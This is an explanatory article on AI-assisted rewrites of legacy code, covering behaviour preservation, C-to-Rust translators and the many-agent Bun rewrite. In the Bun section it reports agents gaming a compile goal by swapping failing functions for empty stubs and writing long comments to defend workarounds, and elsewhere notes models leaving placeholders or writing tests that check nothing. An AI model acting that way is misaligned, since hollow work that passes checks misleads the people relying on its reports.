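# AI rewrites of legacy code: whether behaviour is preserved, and whether AI can engineer something new

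## What it means for a rewritten program to behave the same

Legacy code is software still in use that is hard to change because of its language, design or lost documentation. A rewrite replaces it with a new program meant to do the same job, usually in another programming language. Until recently, a large rewrite took a team of programmers years. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code, can now do much of that work in days or weeks. The owner still has to find out whether the new program behaves as the old one did in every way its users can observe, a property called behaviour preservation.

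Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C, COBOL, Fortran, Python or Rust. A program called a compiler turns source code into instructions that a processor can execute. Python usually uses an interpreter instead, which carries out the program step by step and is convenient but slow. Most serious projects also have a test suite, a collection of automatic checks that each run the program and compare the outcome with an expected one. The statement that decides whether a test passes is called an assertion. For example, an assertion might state that the total on an invoice equals 118.20.

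A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and acting on the results, so it can compile its code, read the error and try again. In *ReCodeAgent*, Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues (2026) used four cooperating agents to translate 118 real projects of about 2,000 lines each. On average, each project took 57 minutes and cost $15.30.

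### Why owners leave a language

One reason is that the people who know it retire. *Information Technology* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, identifies the 11 federal systems most in need of modernisation. They are 23 to 60 years old, and eight use outdated languages. Both of the Treasury's systems on the list run on assembly code and COBOL, a business language from around 1960, and fewer and fewer people have the skills to maintain either. According to Route Fifty's *Government runs on a 64-year-old language. Could AI help change that?* (2023), New Jersey's governor asked for COBOL volunteers in April 2020, when newly laid-off workers were flooding an unemployment system that depended on it.

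Old scientific code is often written in Fortran, but the tools that researchers now want to use are in Python. Rewriting mature scientific code by hand costs too much, so *ForTress* (2026) automates the work with a system that has translated 105,631 lines of Fortran into Python. Other code owners move from Python to compiled languages, because a compiled program can run many times faster.

A C program manages its own memory, and nothing in the language stops it from writing past the end of the space it has allocated. Attackers have exploited such errors for decades. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) describe, in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, the long series of defences that engineers have added around C, including randomised memory layouts, sandboxes and stricter coding standards. Each helped in some cases, but none eliminated the errors. Their laboratory, MIT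 Lincoln Laboratory, does the testing for TRACTOR, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that aims to translate C into Rust automatically. C is usually translated into Rust because Rust's compiler rejects most memory errors before the program runs, its speed is close to C's, and the two languages can call each other, so an owner can replace a system piece by piece.

### A definition

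Programs consist of functions, named pieces that take inputs and return a result. Ibrahimzada and colleagues define a correct translation function by function:

$$\forall i,\ \forall x_s,\ \forall x_t:\quad x_s \mapsto x_t \;\Longrightarrow\; [\![ f_s^i ]\!](x_s) \simeq [\![ f_t^i ]\!](x_t)$$

Here $f_s^i$ is the $i$-th function of the old program (the source) and $f_t^i$ is its counterpart in the new one (the target). The arrow $x_s \mapsto x_t$ means that the two inputs correspond. The double brackets stand for what a function does when it runs, and $\simeq$ means that an outside observer could not tell the results apart. The whole formula means that the old and new functions give observably equal results for every pair of matching inputs.

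Even matching the inputs takes some care, because two languages rarely store the same data in the same way. In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) compare C and Rust versions of a function that checks a list of numbers for duplicates. The C version sorts its working copy in a bare block of memory, while the Rust version uses a small record that holds a capacity, an address and a length, with the numbers stored elsewhere. The two have little in common byte for byte, so Kim and colleagues match them by the list that both represent. *Structuring agentic AI for HPC code modernization* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which a model left to translate Fortran into C++ on its own routinely made errors in array numbering. Fortran counts from 1 by default and C++ from 0, so a line with the index copied unchanged looks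 right and compiles but reads the wrong number.

The definition also requires each old function to have a counterpart in the new program. This holds for a structure-preserving translation, which keeps the old program's files, functions and data structures. A redesign may remove the old functions, so that only what the whole program reads and writes can be compared. The TRACTOR tests include both cases. A translator may reorganise a stand-alone program freely as long as its input and output stay the same, but a library must keep every function that other programs call, with the same name and arguments.

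Kim and colleagues use a one-way version of the definition, which they call refinement. The new program may do only what the old one was allowed to do, $\mathrm{Beh}(\text{new}) \subseteq \mathrm{Beh}(\text{old})$, but it need not be able to do all of it. The difference matters because some programs have several permitted behaviours. C, for example, does not fix the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. If the old program had exactly one possible behaviour, the new one must behave identically.

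### What an observer can see

C officially defines "observable" behaviour because compilers rearrange programs to make them faster and must not change what the programs do. Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft for the committee that maintains the C standard, explains the "as-if" rule: the compiled program may work in any way, provided that its observable behaviour is what the source code prescribes. Oregon State University's *Abstract Machine Model* lists the data in files when the program ends, its interactive input and output, and accesses to specially marked "volatile" memory as observable behaviour, but not running time.

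The TRACTOR tests compare roughly what a user would notice, plus some things that only other programs would. Okhravi and colleagues check the normal output, the error messages, the return code (a number that reports whether the program succeeded or failed) and the files that the program created, changed or deleted. For a library, they check the state it returns. They allow looser matching in some cases, such as decimal fractions, and score speed separately.

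Other owners need fractional results to match exactly. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (2026) concerns a file in the chemistry program GAMESS that had to move from 1977-style to 2008-style Fortran with its numerical behaviour unchanged, because nobody could alter the rest of the million lines of code around it to suit. Computers round after each operation, so in standard double precision (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A translator that regroups a sum can therefore change the last digit. In one translation that Okhravi and colleagues reproduce, the code spells out pi digit by digit instead of using Rust's built-in constant because, according to a comment, the result has to match the C program's to the byte.

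Few formal definitions of program equivalence include running time or memory use, but users notice both. A nightly payroll run that finishes at noon instead of six in the morning has failed, even if every payslip is right. If the new program needs twice the memory, it may crash on the machine that ran the old one. Whoever commissions a rewrite therefore has to decide which differences matter before anyone can check for them.

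### Why no procedure can check every pair of programs

No tool can correctly report, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

A perfect equivalence checker cannot exist, because it could be used to determine whether any program P stops on a given input, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. The argument uses two programs, A and B. Program A runs P on that input, discards the result, and then returns the square of a number the user typed. Program B returns the square immediately. A and B give the same answers if P eventually stops, but if P runs forever, A never returns anything. Checking whether A and B are equivalent would therefore show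 whether P stops.

The theorem rules out only a single method that always gives a correct answer for all programs. It does not prevent anyone from proving that two particular programs agree. Kim and colleagues did so for 486 of 519 small C programs and their Rust translations, found three translations wrong, and could not settle the other 30. Because a real computer has finite memory, one could in principle try every input, but a function of two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about $10^{22}$ years.

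So each practical method has limits. A test suite covers only the inputs someone thought to test. Differential testing, which means running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing what they do, can cover millions more, especially with fuzzing, where a machine generates the inputs, but these are still only a sample. Bounded model checking considers all inputs but follows each loop only up to a fixed number of iterations. Formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification, can cover every execution, but it relies on assumptions about compilers and libraries, and somebody has to find the proof. Ibrahimzada and colleagues' definition covers all inputs, but they acknowledge in the same paragraph that they consider only a subset in practice.

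### Quirks, undefined behaviour and old bugs

So far the old program has served as a fixed standard. It often makes a poor one.

Users rely on program behaviour that nobody promised them. Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who spent years changing code that many other teams depended on, observed that with enough users it no longer matters what the documentation guarantees, because "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". Programmers call this Hyrum's law. Feathers concludes in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* that users can force maintainers to keep behaviour the maintainers never wanted. Suppose an old program misspells a word in an error message, and another script searches for that misspelling to raise an alarm. If a rewrite corrects the spelling, the program will still match its manual, but the script will no longer raise the alarm.

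The same C source code, compiled twice, can give two programs that behave differently without the compiler being at fault. This is because the C standard "imposes no requirements" on some operations, such as writing to the 43rd element of a five-element array, and a compiler may then do anything. This is called undefined behaviour. Svoboda explains that the gap is deliberate, because checking every array access would take time and C's designers wanted speed. Compilers also assume that undefined behaviour never happens. For example, if x is 2,000,000,000, then `(x * 4) / 4` gives 926,258,176 with unsigned 32-bit numbers, which C requires to wrap around. With signed numbers the overflow is undefined, so the compiler may cancel the multiplication against the division and return x. For the same reason, when a programmer writes `if (x + 1 > x)` to guard against overflow, many compilers delete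 the check, since it could fail only if an overflow had occurred. Such surprises often show up only at higher optimisation settings.

Under refinement, Kim and colleagues count every behaviour as permitted once the C program reaches undefined behaviour, so the Rust translation may do anything from that point on. Okhravi and colleagues instead use the compiled program as the standard. If the C code, built with the LLVM compiler on their test machine, reliably prints a certain output, the Rust version should print it too. They currently leave inputs known to trigger undefined behaviour out of the automatic scoring, so this is more a principle than a measurement. The second rule seems closer to what an owner with live users needs, because the owner runs the compiled program. Okhravi and colleagues call the best treatment of undefined behaviour unclear, but consider a silent change of behaviour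 the most dangerous outcome.

Old programs contain many bugs, and that rule can require a translator to reproduce them, even when they are security holes. In *Heimdall*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) translated into Rust 115 small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and found nine bugs in the originals. One program, filetop, copied about four kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory into its output for each filename. Two others gave the size of a 16-byte field as 8, which cut off command names. The developers of the original programs have since fixed eight of the nine bugs. During the translation, each bug appeared only as a difference between the old and new programs, which did not show which one was wrong. Forcing the Rust version to match would reproduce the bug, but accepting every difference would let real mistranslations through.

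Dasu and colleagues therefore require equal behaviour only on runs that avoid a declared list of failures, such as publishing uninitialised memory. A language model sorts the remaining differences into translation errors, which go back for repair, and suspected bugs in the original, which the system reports. This works well for a memory leak, which nobody wants. The cut-off command names are harder to classify, because they are a bug by any reasonable reading, but by Hyrum's law some script may now rely on the shortened form. Somebody who knows the users has to decide whether to fix them, because no tool can settle that from the code alone.

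### Memory safety and the word "unsafe"

Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. Rust guarantees this for ordinary code, but some tasks, such as controlling hardware or calling C libraries, need operations that Rust normally forbids. Programmers put these operations in blocks marked with the word `unsafe`. The Rust Book's *Unsafe Rust* lists five things that a programmer may do only inside such a block, including using a raw memory address that the compiler cannot check. Rust's other checks still apply there. If a memory error turns up later, programmers can look for its cause in the marked blocks.

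A translator can abuse the unsafe marker by putting the whole program inside unsafe blocks, which produces Rust code with C's weaknesses. Okhravi and colleagues show that C2Rust, a transpiler (a rule-based tool that converts source code without a language model), turns a "Hello World" program into eleven lines with unsafe blocks, where a Rust programmer would write three lines without any. Language models can also overuse the marker. According to Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust*, the AI-assisted rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, contained around 13,000 unsafe blocks. Such counts need some caution, since a library that must stand in for a C library cannot avoid the marker altogether. They also don't show whether a program uses its safe code. One team in the TRACTOR programme produced a safe function and an unsafe wrapper, but the wrapper did all the work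 itself and never called the safe function.

Memory safety also conflicts with preserving behaviour. On inputs where the C program wrote past the end of an array and carried on, safe Rust stops with an error, so a memory-safe rewrite cannot behave the same as the original.

### One engineer, one month, one million lines

In December 2025, Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, wrote in a job advert for his team that his goal was to "eliminate every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030" by combining AI with algorithms. His guiding target was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", which is about 100 lines a minute over ordinary working hours. Nobody reads code that fast, so a rewrite at that pace depends entirely on automatic checking.

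The post caused an uproar, and four days later Hunt added that his team was researching migration between languages and that Windows was not being rewritten in Rust with AI. Frank X. Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, confirmed to Windows Latest that the company had no such plans for Windows 11 (*Microsoft denies rewriting Windows 11 using AI*, 2025). The slogan stayed in the edited post, and it is fairest to read it as a research group's target.

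Arie van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, admired the ambition but called it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise millions of lines in months. He was less concerned about Microsoft, which probably has good tests already, than about board members in government and finance who would love to believe the claim and wait. He advised them to start immediately on five things: untangle the system so that they can replace it one component at a time; learn what behaviour they want, so that somebody can interpret discrepancies; make the code more uniform; extend the tests, using the old system's output as the expected answers; and arrange to run the old and new versions side by side.

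None of these steps involves translating code, so the objection does not depend on how well a model translates. Better models may make the steps cheaper, and van Deursen grants that AI can help with some of them. But if a board does not know which of its system's behaviours are bugs, translating the code faster will not help it find out.

Whether a rewritten program can replace the old one, and what evidence would show that it can, is easily confused with whether whoever rewrote it can engineer something new. A rewrite starts from a finished program. Somebody has already made the design decisions, and the program can be run on any input to find the output the rewrite should match. An engineer with an unsolved problem has no such program to consult. A model might translate a million lines without a mistake and still be unable to design the original system, so its ability to make something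 new needs separate evidence.

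## Choosing how to translate the code

There are four main ways to translate a program into another language: use a transpiler's output as it is, have a language model clean up that output, have a model translate the program one function at a time, or have AI agents plan and carry out the whole translation. Most published comparisons concern C and Rust, and they need careful reading because research teams measure success differently. Some count a translation as successful if it compiles, some only if it passes every test, and some look mainly at how much unsafe code remains.

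### A transpiler alone

This C function adds up a list of numbers. It receives the memory address of the first number, `a`, and the length of the list, `n`:

```c
int sum(const int *a, int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        total += a[i];
    return total;
}
```

The transpiler C2Rust would turn it into roughly this:

```rust
unsafe fn sum(a: *const i32, n: i32) -> i32 {
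    let mut total = 0;
    let mut i = 0;
    while i < n {
        total += *a.offset(i as isize);
        i += 1;
    }
    return total;
}
```

The two versions match almost line for line. The type `*const i32` is a raw pointer, an unchecked address that requires the word `unsafe`. If a caller passes a length of ten for a list of five numbers, both versions read past the end of the list.

*Automatically Translating C to Rust* (Hong and Ryu, 2025) explains why rules cannot easily do better. Rust code has to state which pointer may free a piece of memory and which may only use it. C code leaves this implicit, so a translator has to work it out from the rest of the program.

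C2Rust runs quickly, gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to use, but it requires work before and after the translation. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) tried it on six interpreters written in C. They first had to change how each program was built, and then correct errors in the generated Rust. Four of the translations passed every available test and a fifth passed 184 of 187. The sixth failed all 154 of its tests because C2Rust mishandled a common C technique for records of variable length. The output was also bulky. Awk, for example, grew from 6,332 lines to 28,215 and contained 2,327 raw pointer declarations.

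C2Rust also drops part of the source of some C programs. A C file often holds alternative code for different machines or options, and a tool called the preprocessor chooses among the alternatives before compilation. Schesch and Ernst point out in *Agentic C to Rust translation* that C2Rust runs the preprocessor once, so the Rust version keeps only one configuration.

### Cleaning up after a transpiler

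Since C2Rust's output usually works, an owner can deploy it and then make it safer step by step. Hong and Ryu favour a series of automatic passes, each analysing the program for one unsafe pattern and replacing it. By late 2025, researchers had written such passes for only four patterns, including locks and pointers to single objects.

A language model can make changes that nobody has written a rule for. *ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to rewrite C2Rust's output. For each function, starting with those that call no others, the model writes a safe version and a thin wrapper. The wrapper keeps the old name, takes the old raw pointers, converts them and calls the safe version, so the rest of the program can stay as it is. The system then compiles the whole program and runs its tests. After five failed attempts, it restores the original unsafe function. Later,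 a rule-based pass removes most of the wrappers, and an agent works on problems that span many files, such as global variables. The agent completed 790 of 1,133 such tasks.

Across 15 programs with 197,706 lines of C, this cut the number of unsafe lines by 37.8%, from about 138,000 to 86,000. Every program still passed all its tests because the system discards any change that fails one. But the tests reached only 945 of the 2,366 functions, so the system would keep a wrong translation in the other 60% as long as it compiled.

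A clean-up can also break code that worked. C2SaferRust, another tool that has a model rewrite C2Rust's output, sometimes replaces a raw pointer in a function's parameters with a safer Rust type, so C programs can no longer call the function. When Schesch and Ernst tested both tools, C2Rust's translations passed 204 of 338 test cases and C2SaferRust's versions passed 154. They concluded that a fresh translation works better than repairing unsafe Rust, although they were comparing their own system with other people's.

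*From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) takes the gradual approach furthest. It concerns iodine, a 12,500-line program that carries internet traffic inside domain name requests. Agents started with an unsafe Rust version and rewrote it piece by piece into the style a Rust programmer would use, compiling and testing the program after each step. The main advantage is that if a test fails, the last change is probably the cause.

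### One function at a time

Translation by neural networks began with single functions. In 2020 TransCoder, one of the first such systems, popularised scoring translations by whether they compute the right results. *Lost in Translation* (Pan and colleagues, 2024) classified the bugs that language models introduced when translating code. The models have since improved, and the systems around them now handle whole programs and return compiler errors and failed tests to the model for another try.

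*SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these repair loops help on 2,653 short C programs, mostly solutions to programming puzzles. A translation counted as successful only if it passed all its tests. GPT-4o's first attempts succeeded for 54% of the programs, and repair raised this to 80%. Getting a translation to compile was much easier than getting it to behave correctly. Of the 558 translations that failed to compile at first, compiler feedback fixed 522, but only 43% of those then passed their tests. The gap between compiling and passing matters more than the percentages, because GPT-4o is now an old model.

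A model has to translate a long program in pieces, usually starting with functions that depend on no others and working upwards, so that each new function can call ones already translated. The system in *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) gives the model one piece of C at a time, along with the data structures it uses and the names, inputs and return types of the translated functions it calls. Each request stays small because it doesn't include the whole program, but this also means that two translated pieces can each look right and still not work together.

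To prevent this, *EvoC2Rust* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) first builds a Rust skeleton of the whole project, in which every function contains only a placeholder. Once the skeleton compiles, a model fills in the functions, after which rules and model calls repair the compilation errors. On industrial projects, 92% of the modules compiled and 90% passed their tests. But when Sim and colleagues ran EvoC2Rust with GPT-4o on seven standard Unix utilities, none of the complete programs compiled. Researchers testing a rival's tool may not get the best out of it, but the result shows why module scores are a poor guide to whole programs.

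*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's tool IDEAS, which leaves the model very little to decide. Ordinary software picks the next function or data structure, gathers the relevant code and inserts the model's translation. A compiler setting rejects any unsafe code outside the wrappers. If tests are available, IDEAS replaces the original function in the C program with the new Rust one, runs the tests on the combined program, and translates the function again if a test fails. Without this feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced translations that passed every test for 73 of 80 small projects, and GPT-5.4 did so for 63. With feedback, the totals rose to 75 and 70.

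In a larger trial, Arvinte and Cornelius withheld the tests. IDEAS translated about 112,000 lines of C from a command-line version of Git, the program that most programmers use to track changes to their code. It translated the code in about 4,600 pieces at roughly 55 cents each, or $2,500 in all. The resulting Rust compiled and contained no unsafe code. The command `git help` worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. In one place the Rust compared the addresses of two objects when it should have compared their contents. In others the model had left placeholders instead of file operations, and the compiler had accepted them.

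Repairs took eight hours of a developer's time and $6.50 of model use, which is little for a program of this size. Afterwards the project's benchmark script ran without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own code, but no other command was shown to match exactly.

Mistakes in translating data structures do more harm, because every later function builds on those structures. IDEAS has the model write code that converts each structure from C to Rust and back, and tests whether the data comes back unchanged. This catches lost information, but a model can write a converter or a test that checks nothing.

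### Agents translating the whole program

An agent that sees all the code can change how functions call each other, because it can also change every caller. It might reduce the earlier example to this:

```rust
fn sum(a: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    a.iter().sum()
}
```

The type `&[i32]` is a slice, which holds an address and a length together, so no caller can pass a length that does not match the list. The function needs no unsafe code. But C has no slices, so a C program can call this function only through a wrapper, which may introduce errors. For example, if a C caller passes a length of −1, the original returns 0 because its loop never starts. A wrapper that simply converts −1 to Rust's unsigned length type would try to create a slice of about 18 quintillion numbers.

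ACTOR, built by Schesch (Amazon) and Ernst (University of Washington), consists mainly of instructions for an off-the-shelf coding agent such as Claude Code. The agent first translates the C program into Rust. It is told to reproduce the program's bugs and to keep fixing the new code until it compiles without errors. In a separate step, it writes tests that run the old and new code on the same inputs, and it repairs the Rust wherever the results differ. The agent itself decides how to divide the work.

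The instructions still matter. Removing the instruction to compile the code, read the errors and fix them cut the number of cases passed from 319 to 249 out of 338. When Schesch and Ernst gave the agent the instructions for stand-alone programs but asked it to translate libraries, only 4 of 149 worked, because it hadn't been told that C programs would need to call the result. Advice to split the job into subtasks made almost no difference. The instructions should therefore focus on what the agent cannot learn from the source code, such as which programs will call the translated code.

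Running all 338 cases cost $93 with one agent product and about $570 with another that charged differently. The largest program, with 6,611 lines, cost $3.61 and took 76 minutes with the cheaper product.

Agents can handle other language pairs without new translation rules. ReCodeAgent, a four-agent system by Ibrahimzada and colleagues, translates C to Rust, Go to Rust, Java to Python and Python to JavaScript. One agent studies the project, another plans a matching set of files and names, and the other two translate the code and check it. All 18 of the Go, Java and Python projects compiled after translation, as did 89 of the 100 C projects. The translations passed 1,822 of 2,107 tests that the agents had not seen, compared with 542 for earlier tools. They passed 3,629 of the 3,642 extra tests that ReCodeAgent wrote itself. The pass rate was lower on the unseen tests partly because some projects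 did not compile and some of those tests contained errors, but the gap is still a reason to check translations with tests that the translator did not write.

Habibi, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed the system in *CodeMeepo* around that concern. They choose an outside test suite before the work begins and tell the agents not to change it. The agents translate one piece of functionality at a time, and after each one they rerun the tests for all earlier pieces. At the end, an agent that cannot edit the code compares the old and new programs and lists anything missing as further work.

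On nine projects, CodeMeepo's translations passed 1,334 of 1,348 tests. The team's reimplementation of ReCodeAgent, using the same model, passed 1,129. The hardest project was a 15,554-line Python program that manages the optical modules in network switches. CodeMeepo's Rust version passed all 105 tests and ReCodeAgent's passed 53. The researchers wrote those tests themselves, so an outside trial would be stronger evidence. The final comparison of old and new code found four behaviours that no test covered.

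### TRACTOR's tests of the rival routes

DARPA's TRACTOR programme funds several teams, including Intel's and one at the University of Washington, and tests their translators on common material, which is the source of the 338 cases that Schesch and Ernst used. These include 123 tiny single-file programs, 86 somewhat larger ones, and a program that generates textures for computer graphics. The other 128 cases are different configurations of SPHINCS+, a program for digital signatures. The table gives Schesch and Ernst's results, with a column that leaves out SPHINCS+. A case counts as passed only if the translation passes every hidden test.

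| System | Route | Passed, all 338 | Passed, without SPHINCS+ (210) | Share of code that is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2Rust | Transpiler alone | 204 | 204 | 70% |
| C2SaferRust | Transpiler, then model | 154 | 154 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | One request for the whole program | 154 | 154 | 10% |
| ACTOR with Kiro | Agent | 325 | 197 | 50% |
| ACTOR with Claude Code | Agent | 319 | 203 | 53% |

ACTOR's lead in the total comes entirely from SPHINCS+. C2Rust failed on all 128 versions of that program because two files declare the same function with different return types, and C2Rust copied both declarations. On the other 210 cases, C2Rust did slightly better than ACTOR. For small programs, then, an owner who cares only about behaviour gains little from using an agent like ACTOR instead of a transpiler, although ACTOR's code is shorter and contains less unsafe Rust.

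SPHINCS+ also accounts for most of the benefit of ACTOR's testing step. Kiro's translations passed for 36 of the 128 versions without that step and for all 128 with it. A digital signature is a good target for such tests because almost any mistake changes the whole output. Tests help an agent much less when a program's errors show up only on rare inputs.

Half of ACTOR's output is unsafe, largely because TRACTOR requires the translated code to be callable from C. On CRUST-Bench, a set of 100 C projects whose translations don't have to be callable from C, the unsafe share fell to 1%. ACTOR passed the tests for 56 of the 87 CRUST-Bench projects that Schesch and Ernst considered usable, and for 82 when it could see the tests. Schesch and Ernst examined the 26 projects that passed only when ACTOR could see the tests, and found real translation errors in 5. In the other 21, the tests required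 results that the original C program does not produce.

In a more demanding trial, DARPA's team chose libgit2, a large library that lets other programs use Git, and ran six new translators on it. According to Schesch and Ernst, the team reported that "only one out of six teams produced something even close to correct", and that the one was ACTOR. Reviewers also gave ACTOR's code the best score for Rust style, 4.2 out of 5, against 3.6 for the next best. This trial is especially useful evidence because Schesch and Ernst had tuned their instructions on the same small programs they used for scoring, and libgit2 was not among them. Code that is "close to correct" is not good enough to replace a working library. Newer models may do better, but this result and Intel's crash on similar code suggest that success on programs of a few hundred lines does not carry over to programs of 100,000 lines.

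### Keeping the old structure or redesigning

A structure-preserving translation lets the owner check each new function against the original, by testing or, for small functions, with a model checker. People who know the old program can also find their way around the new one. The drawback is that the Rust code keeps its C design. In *Agentic translation of C to Rust*, a shorter article by Schesch and Ernst on the same system, two experienced Rust programmers rated a sample of correct translations for style. C2Rust's translations averaged 1.0 out of 5, the lowest possible score, and the agent's averaged 3.0.

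Some programs, such as interpreters, gain a great deal from a redesign. Interpreters often run code from strangers, which makes memory errors dangerous, and features such as error handling are spread over many functions. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues built Reboot to translate their six interpreters. Its agents first remove features from the C program one at a time until only a tiny working version is left. They translate this version into Rust, then add the features back, testing after each step. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, the smallest version can only print text. The agents may reorganise the code freely.

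All six Rust versions contained no unsafe code and passed every test the agents had been given, but they passed between 62% and 92% of a second set that the agents had never seen. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost $460 to $1,780 and needed a person to step in between 1 and 11 times.

Translating feature by feature helped. Reboot's translation of mujs passed 84% of the tests that the C version passes in an official JavaScript test set. When the same agents translated the whole program at once, their translation passed 36%.

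If users depend on undocumented details, even 92% is a poor result, and keeping the old structure is probably better at first. A redesign makes more sense when memory safety is the main reason for the rewrite and somebody can write many more tests. The owner can also wait to redesign until a faithful Rust version is running, as with iodine.

### Replacing piece by piece or all at once

Replacing a program piece by piece keeps a working version available throughout. The owner can stop halfway and still have gained something. But the old and new code must run together, and every call between them may need a wrapper that converts data in both directions. The wrappers add unsafe code and can contain bugs, and somebody eventually has to remove them. Some pairs of languages cannot easily call each other.

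An all-at-once replacement, such as Bun's, avoids this temporary glue code and leaves more freedom to redesign. But the new program can't do useful work until it is complete, and if it then doesn't work correctly, the fault could be anywhere in it. Good tests are therefore more important than in a gradual replacement.

Many large systems allow a compromise because they consist of separate programs that exchange data. An owner can rewrite one program in full and leave the rest alone. Habibi and colleagues did this with the network-switch program, which communicates with the rest of the system mainly through databases. Their tests checked the databases and the emulated hardware, not the program's internal code, so the same tests could be used for the Python and Rust versions. If a system isn't divided this way, its owner may have to separate the parts before translating anything. Van Deursen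 put this untangling first on his list.

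## Running a large rewrite with many agents

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month, is a well-documented case of replacing all the code at once. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how about 64 agents at a time translated it from the language Zig into Rust over 11 days in May 2026. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. His account is detailed and admits that a good deal went wrong, but he has an obvious interest in the project's success.

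Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer, whereas JavaScript frees memory automatically. Bun has to combine the two approaches, and its developers kept finding memory that the program never freed, freed twice or used after freeing. Ordinary Rust code frees memory automatically, and the compiler rejects most attempts to use it afterwards. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew Bun well would need about a year to translate its 535,496 lines by hand. They would have to stop fixing bugs and adding features in the meantime, so he thinks nobody would have done it.

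### Writing the rules first

Sumner decided to replace all of Bun at once. He chose to keep its structure so that his colleagues would recognise the code, and to leave improvements in style for later. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern in the Zig code into Rust, and Claude wrote up the answers as a porting guide.

*What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the guide ran to about 600 lines, and quotes some of its rules. One banned Rust's standard functions for files and networking, because Bun has its own. Another let an agent rearrange code that Rust's compiler would otherwise reject, as long as the agent left a comment marking the change. Anyone comparing the two versions later would then know the difference was deliberate.

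The translating agents could not learn from the guide how long each piece of memory stays valid, which Rust calls its lifetime. Zig code, like C code, leaves this implicit. Sumner therefore had other agents examine every field of every data structure in Bun, trace how the program used it and propose a lifetime. Two more agents checked each proposal. The results went into a table for the translating agents to consult, and Sumner read through the guide and the table himself.

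He tried the rules on three files before starting on all 1,448. Anthropic (2026) describes the trial in a guide to code migration based partly on Bun. One agent translated the files according to the rules, and another translated them as a senior Rust engineer would. A third compared the results and turned the differences into new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through the whole translation. Anthropic recommends throwing the trial translations away, since their only purpose is to improve the rules.

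### From 1,448 files to a working program

The full translation went wrong after about two minutes because the agents were sharing one copy of the code and wiping out each other's work. One agent ran a Git command that sets aside all unfinished changes, another ran the command that restores them, and then an agent ran one that discards them. Sumner could not give each agent its own copy because the disk would have filled up, so he had Claude change the instructions to let agents save their own files but not run any Git command that affected other files. He also banned the compiler at this stage because it was slow. He then made four copies of the code and assigned 16 agents to each.

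According to Sumner's hourly log, the agents added nearly 800,000 lines on 4 May, the first day of translation. None of the finished draft worked, and most of the remaining time went into repairing it.

The first list of repairs came from the compiler. Sumner wanted to divide the Rust code into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster, but some packages depended on each other in a circle, which Rust does not allow. After agents removed these circular dependencies, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A script saved the errors, grouped them by package and divided them among the 64 agents. The agents did not run the compiler again after each fix, because so many compilations at once would have slowed all the agents down. Gergely says this stage took about 12 hours, much of it while Sumner and his team slept.

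Some agents were told to get the packages to compile and cheated by replacing functions that would not compile with stubs, which are empty functions that compile but do none of the work. Agents also began writing long comments to defend their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that both habits stopped within a few hours.

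At least one placeholder still reached users. An agent had given an internal table a temporary size, and real projects needed a bigger one. A missing function usually makes a program fail quickly, but a table that is too small causes trouble only in a large enough project.

The next stage was smoke testing, which checks that a program starts and performs its basic tasks. At first the new Bun crashed before it could print its version number. Agents fixed the crashes one command at a time until Bun could run a test file.

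They could then use Bun's own test suite. The tests are in TypeScript, which is JavaScript with type declarations, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. The agents took about 100 test files at a time and fixed whatever failed. Some of the tests write gigabytes to disk or start around 10,000 processes. Sumner limited the tests' memory and processor time, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

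The last stage was to run the test suite automatically on Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two kinds of processor. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Linux passed the whole suite a day and a half later, and Windows took longest. On 14 May the suite passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the Rust code into the main version of Bun. The work had taken 6,778 commits, or saved sets of changes. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that the suite checks nearly 1.4 million assertions on Linux.

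### What the reviewing agents could catch

Four agents handled each change. An implementer wrote it, two reviewers looked for faults, and a fixer corrected them. Sumner calls this adversarial review because the reviewers' only job was to find reasons the code would fail. Each reviewer worked in a separate conversation, without seeing the implementer's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner believes that a model, like a human programmer, is biased towards getting its own code accepted.

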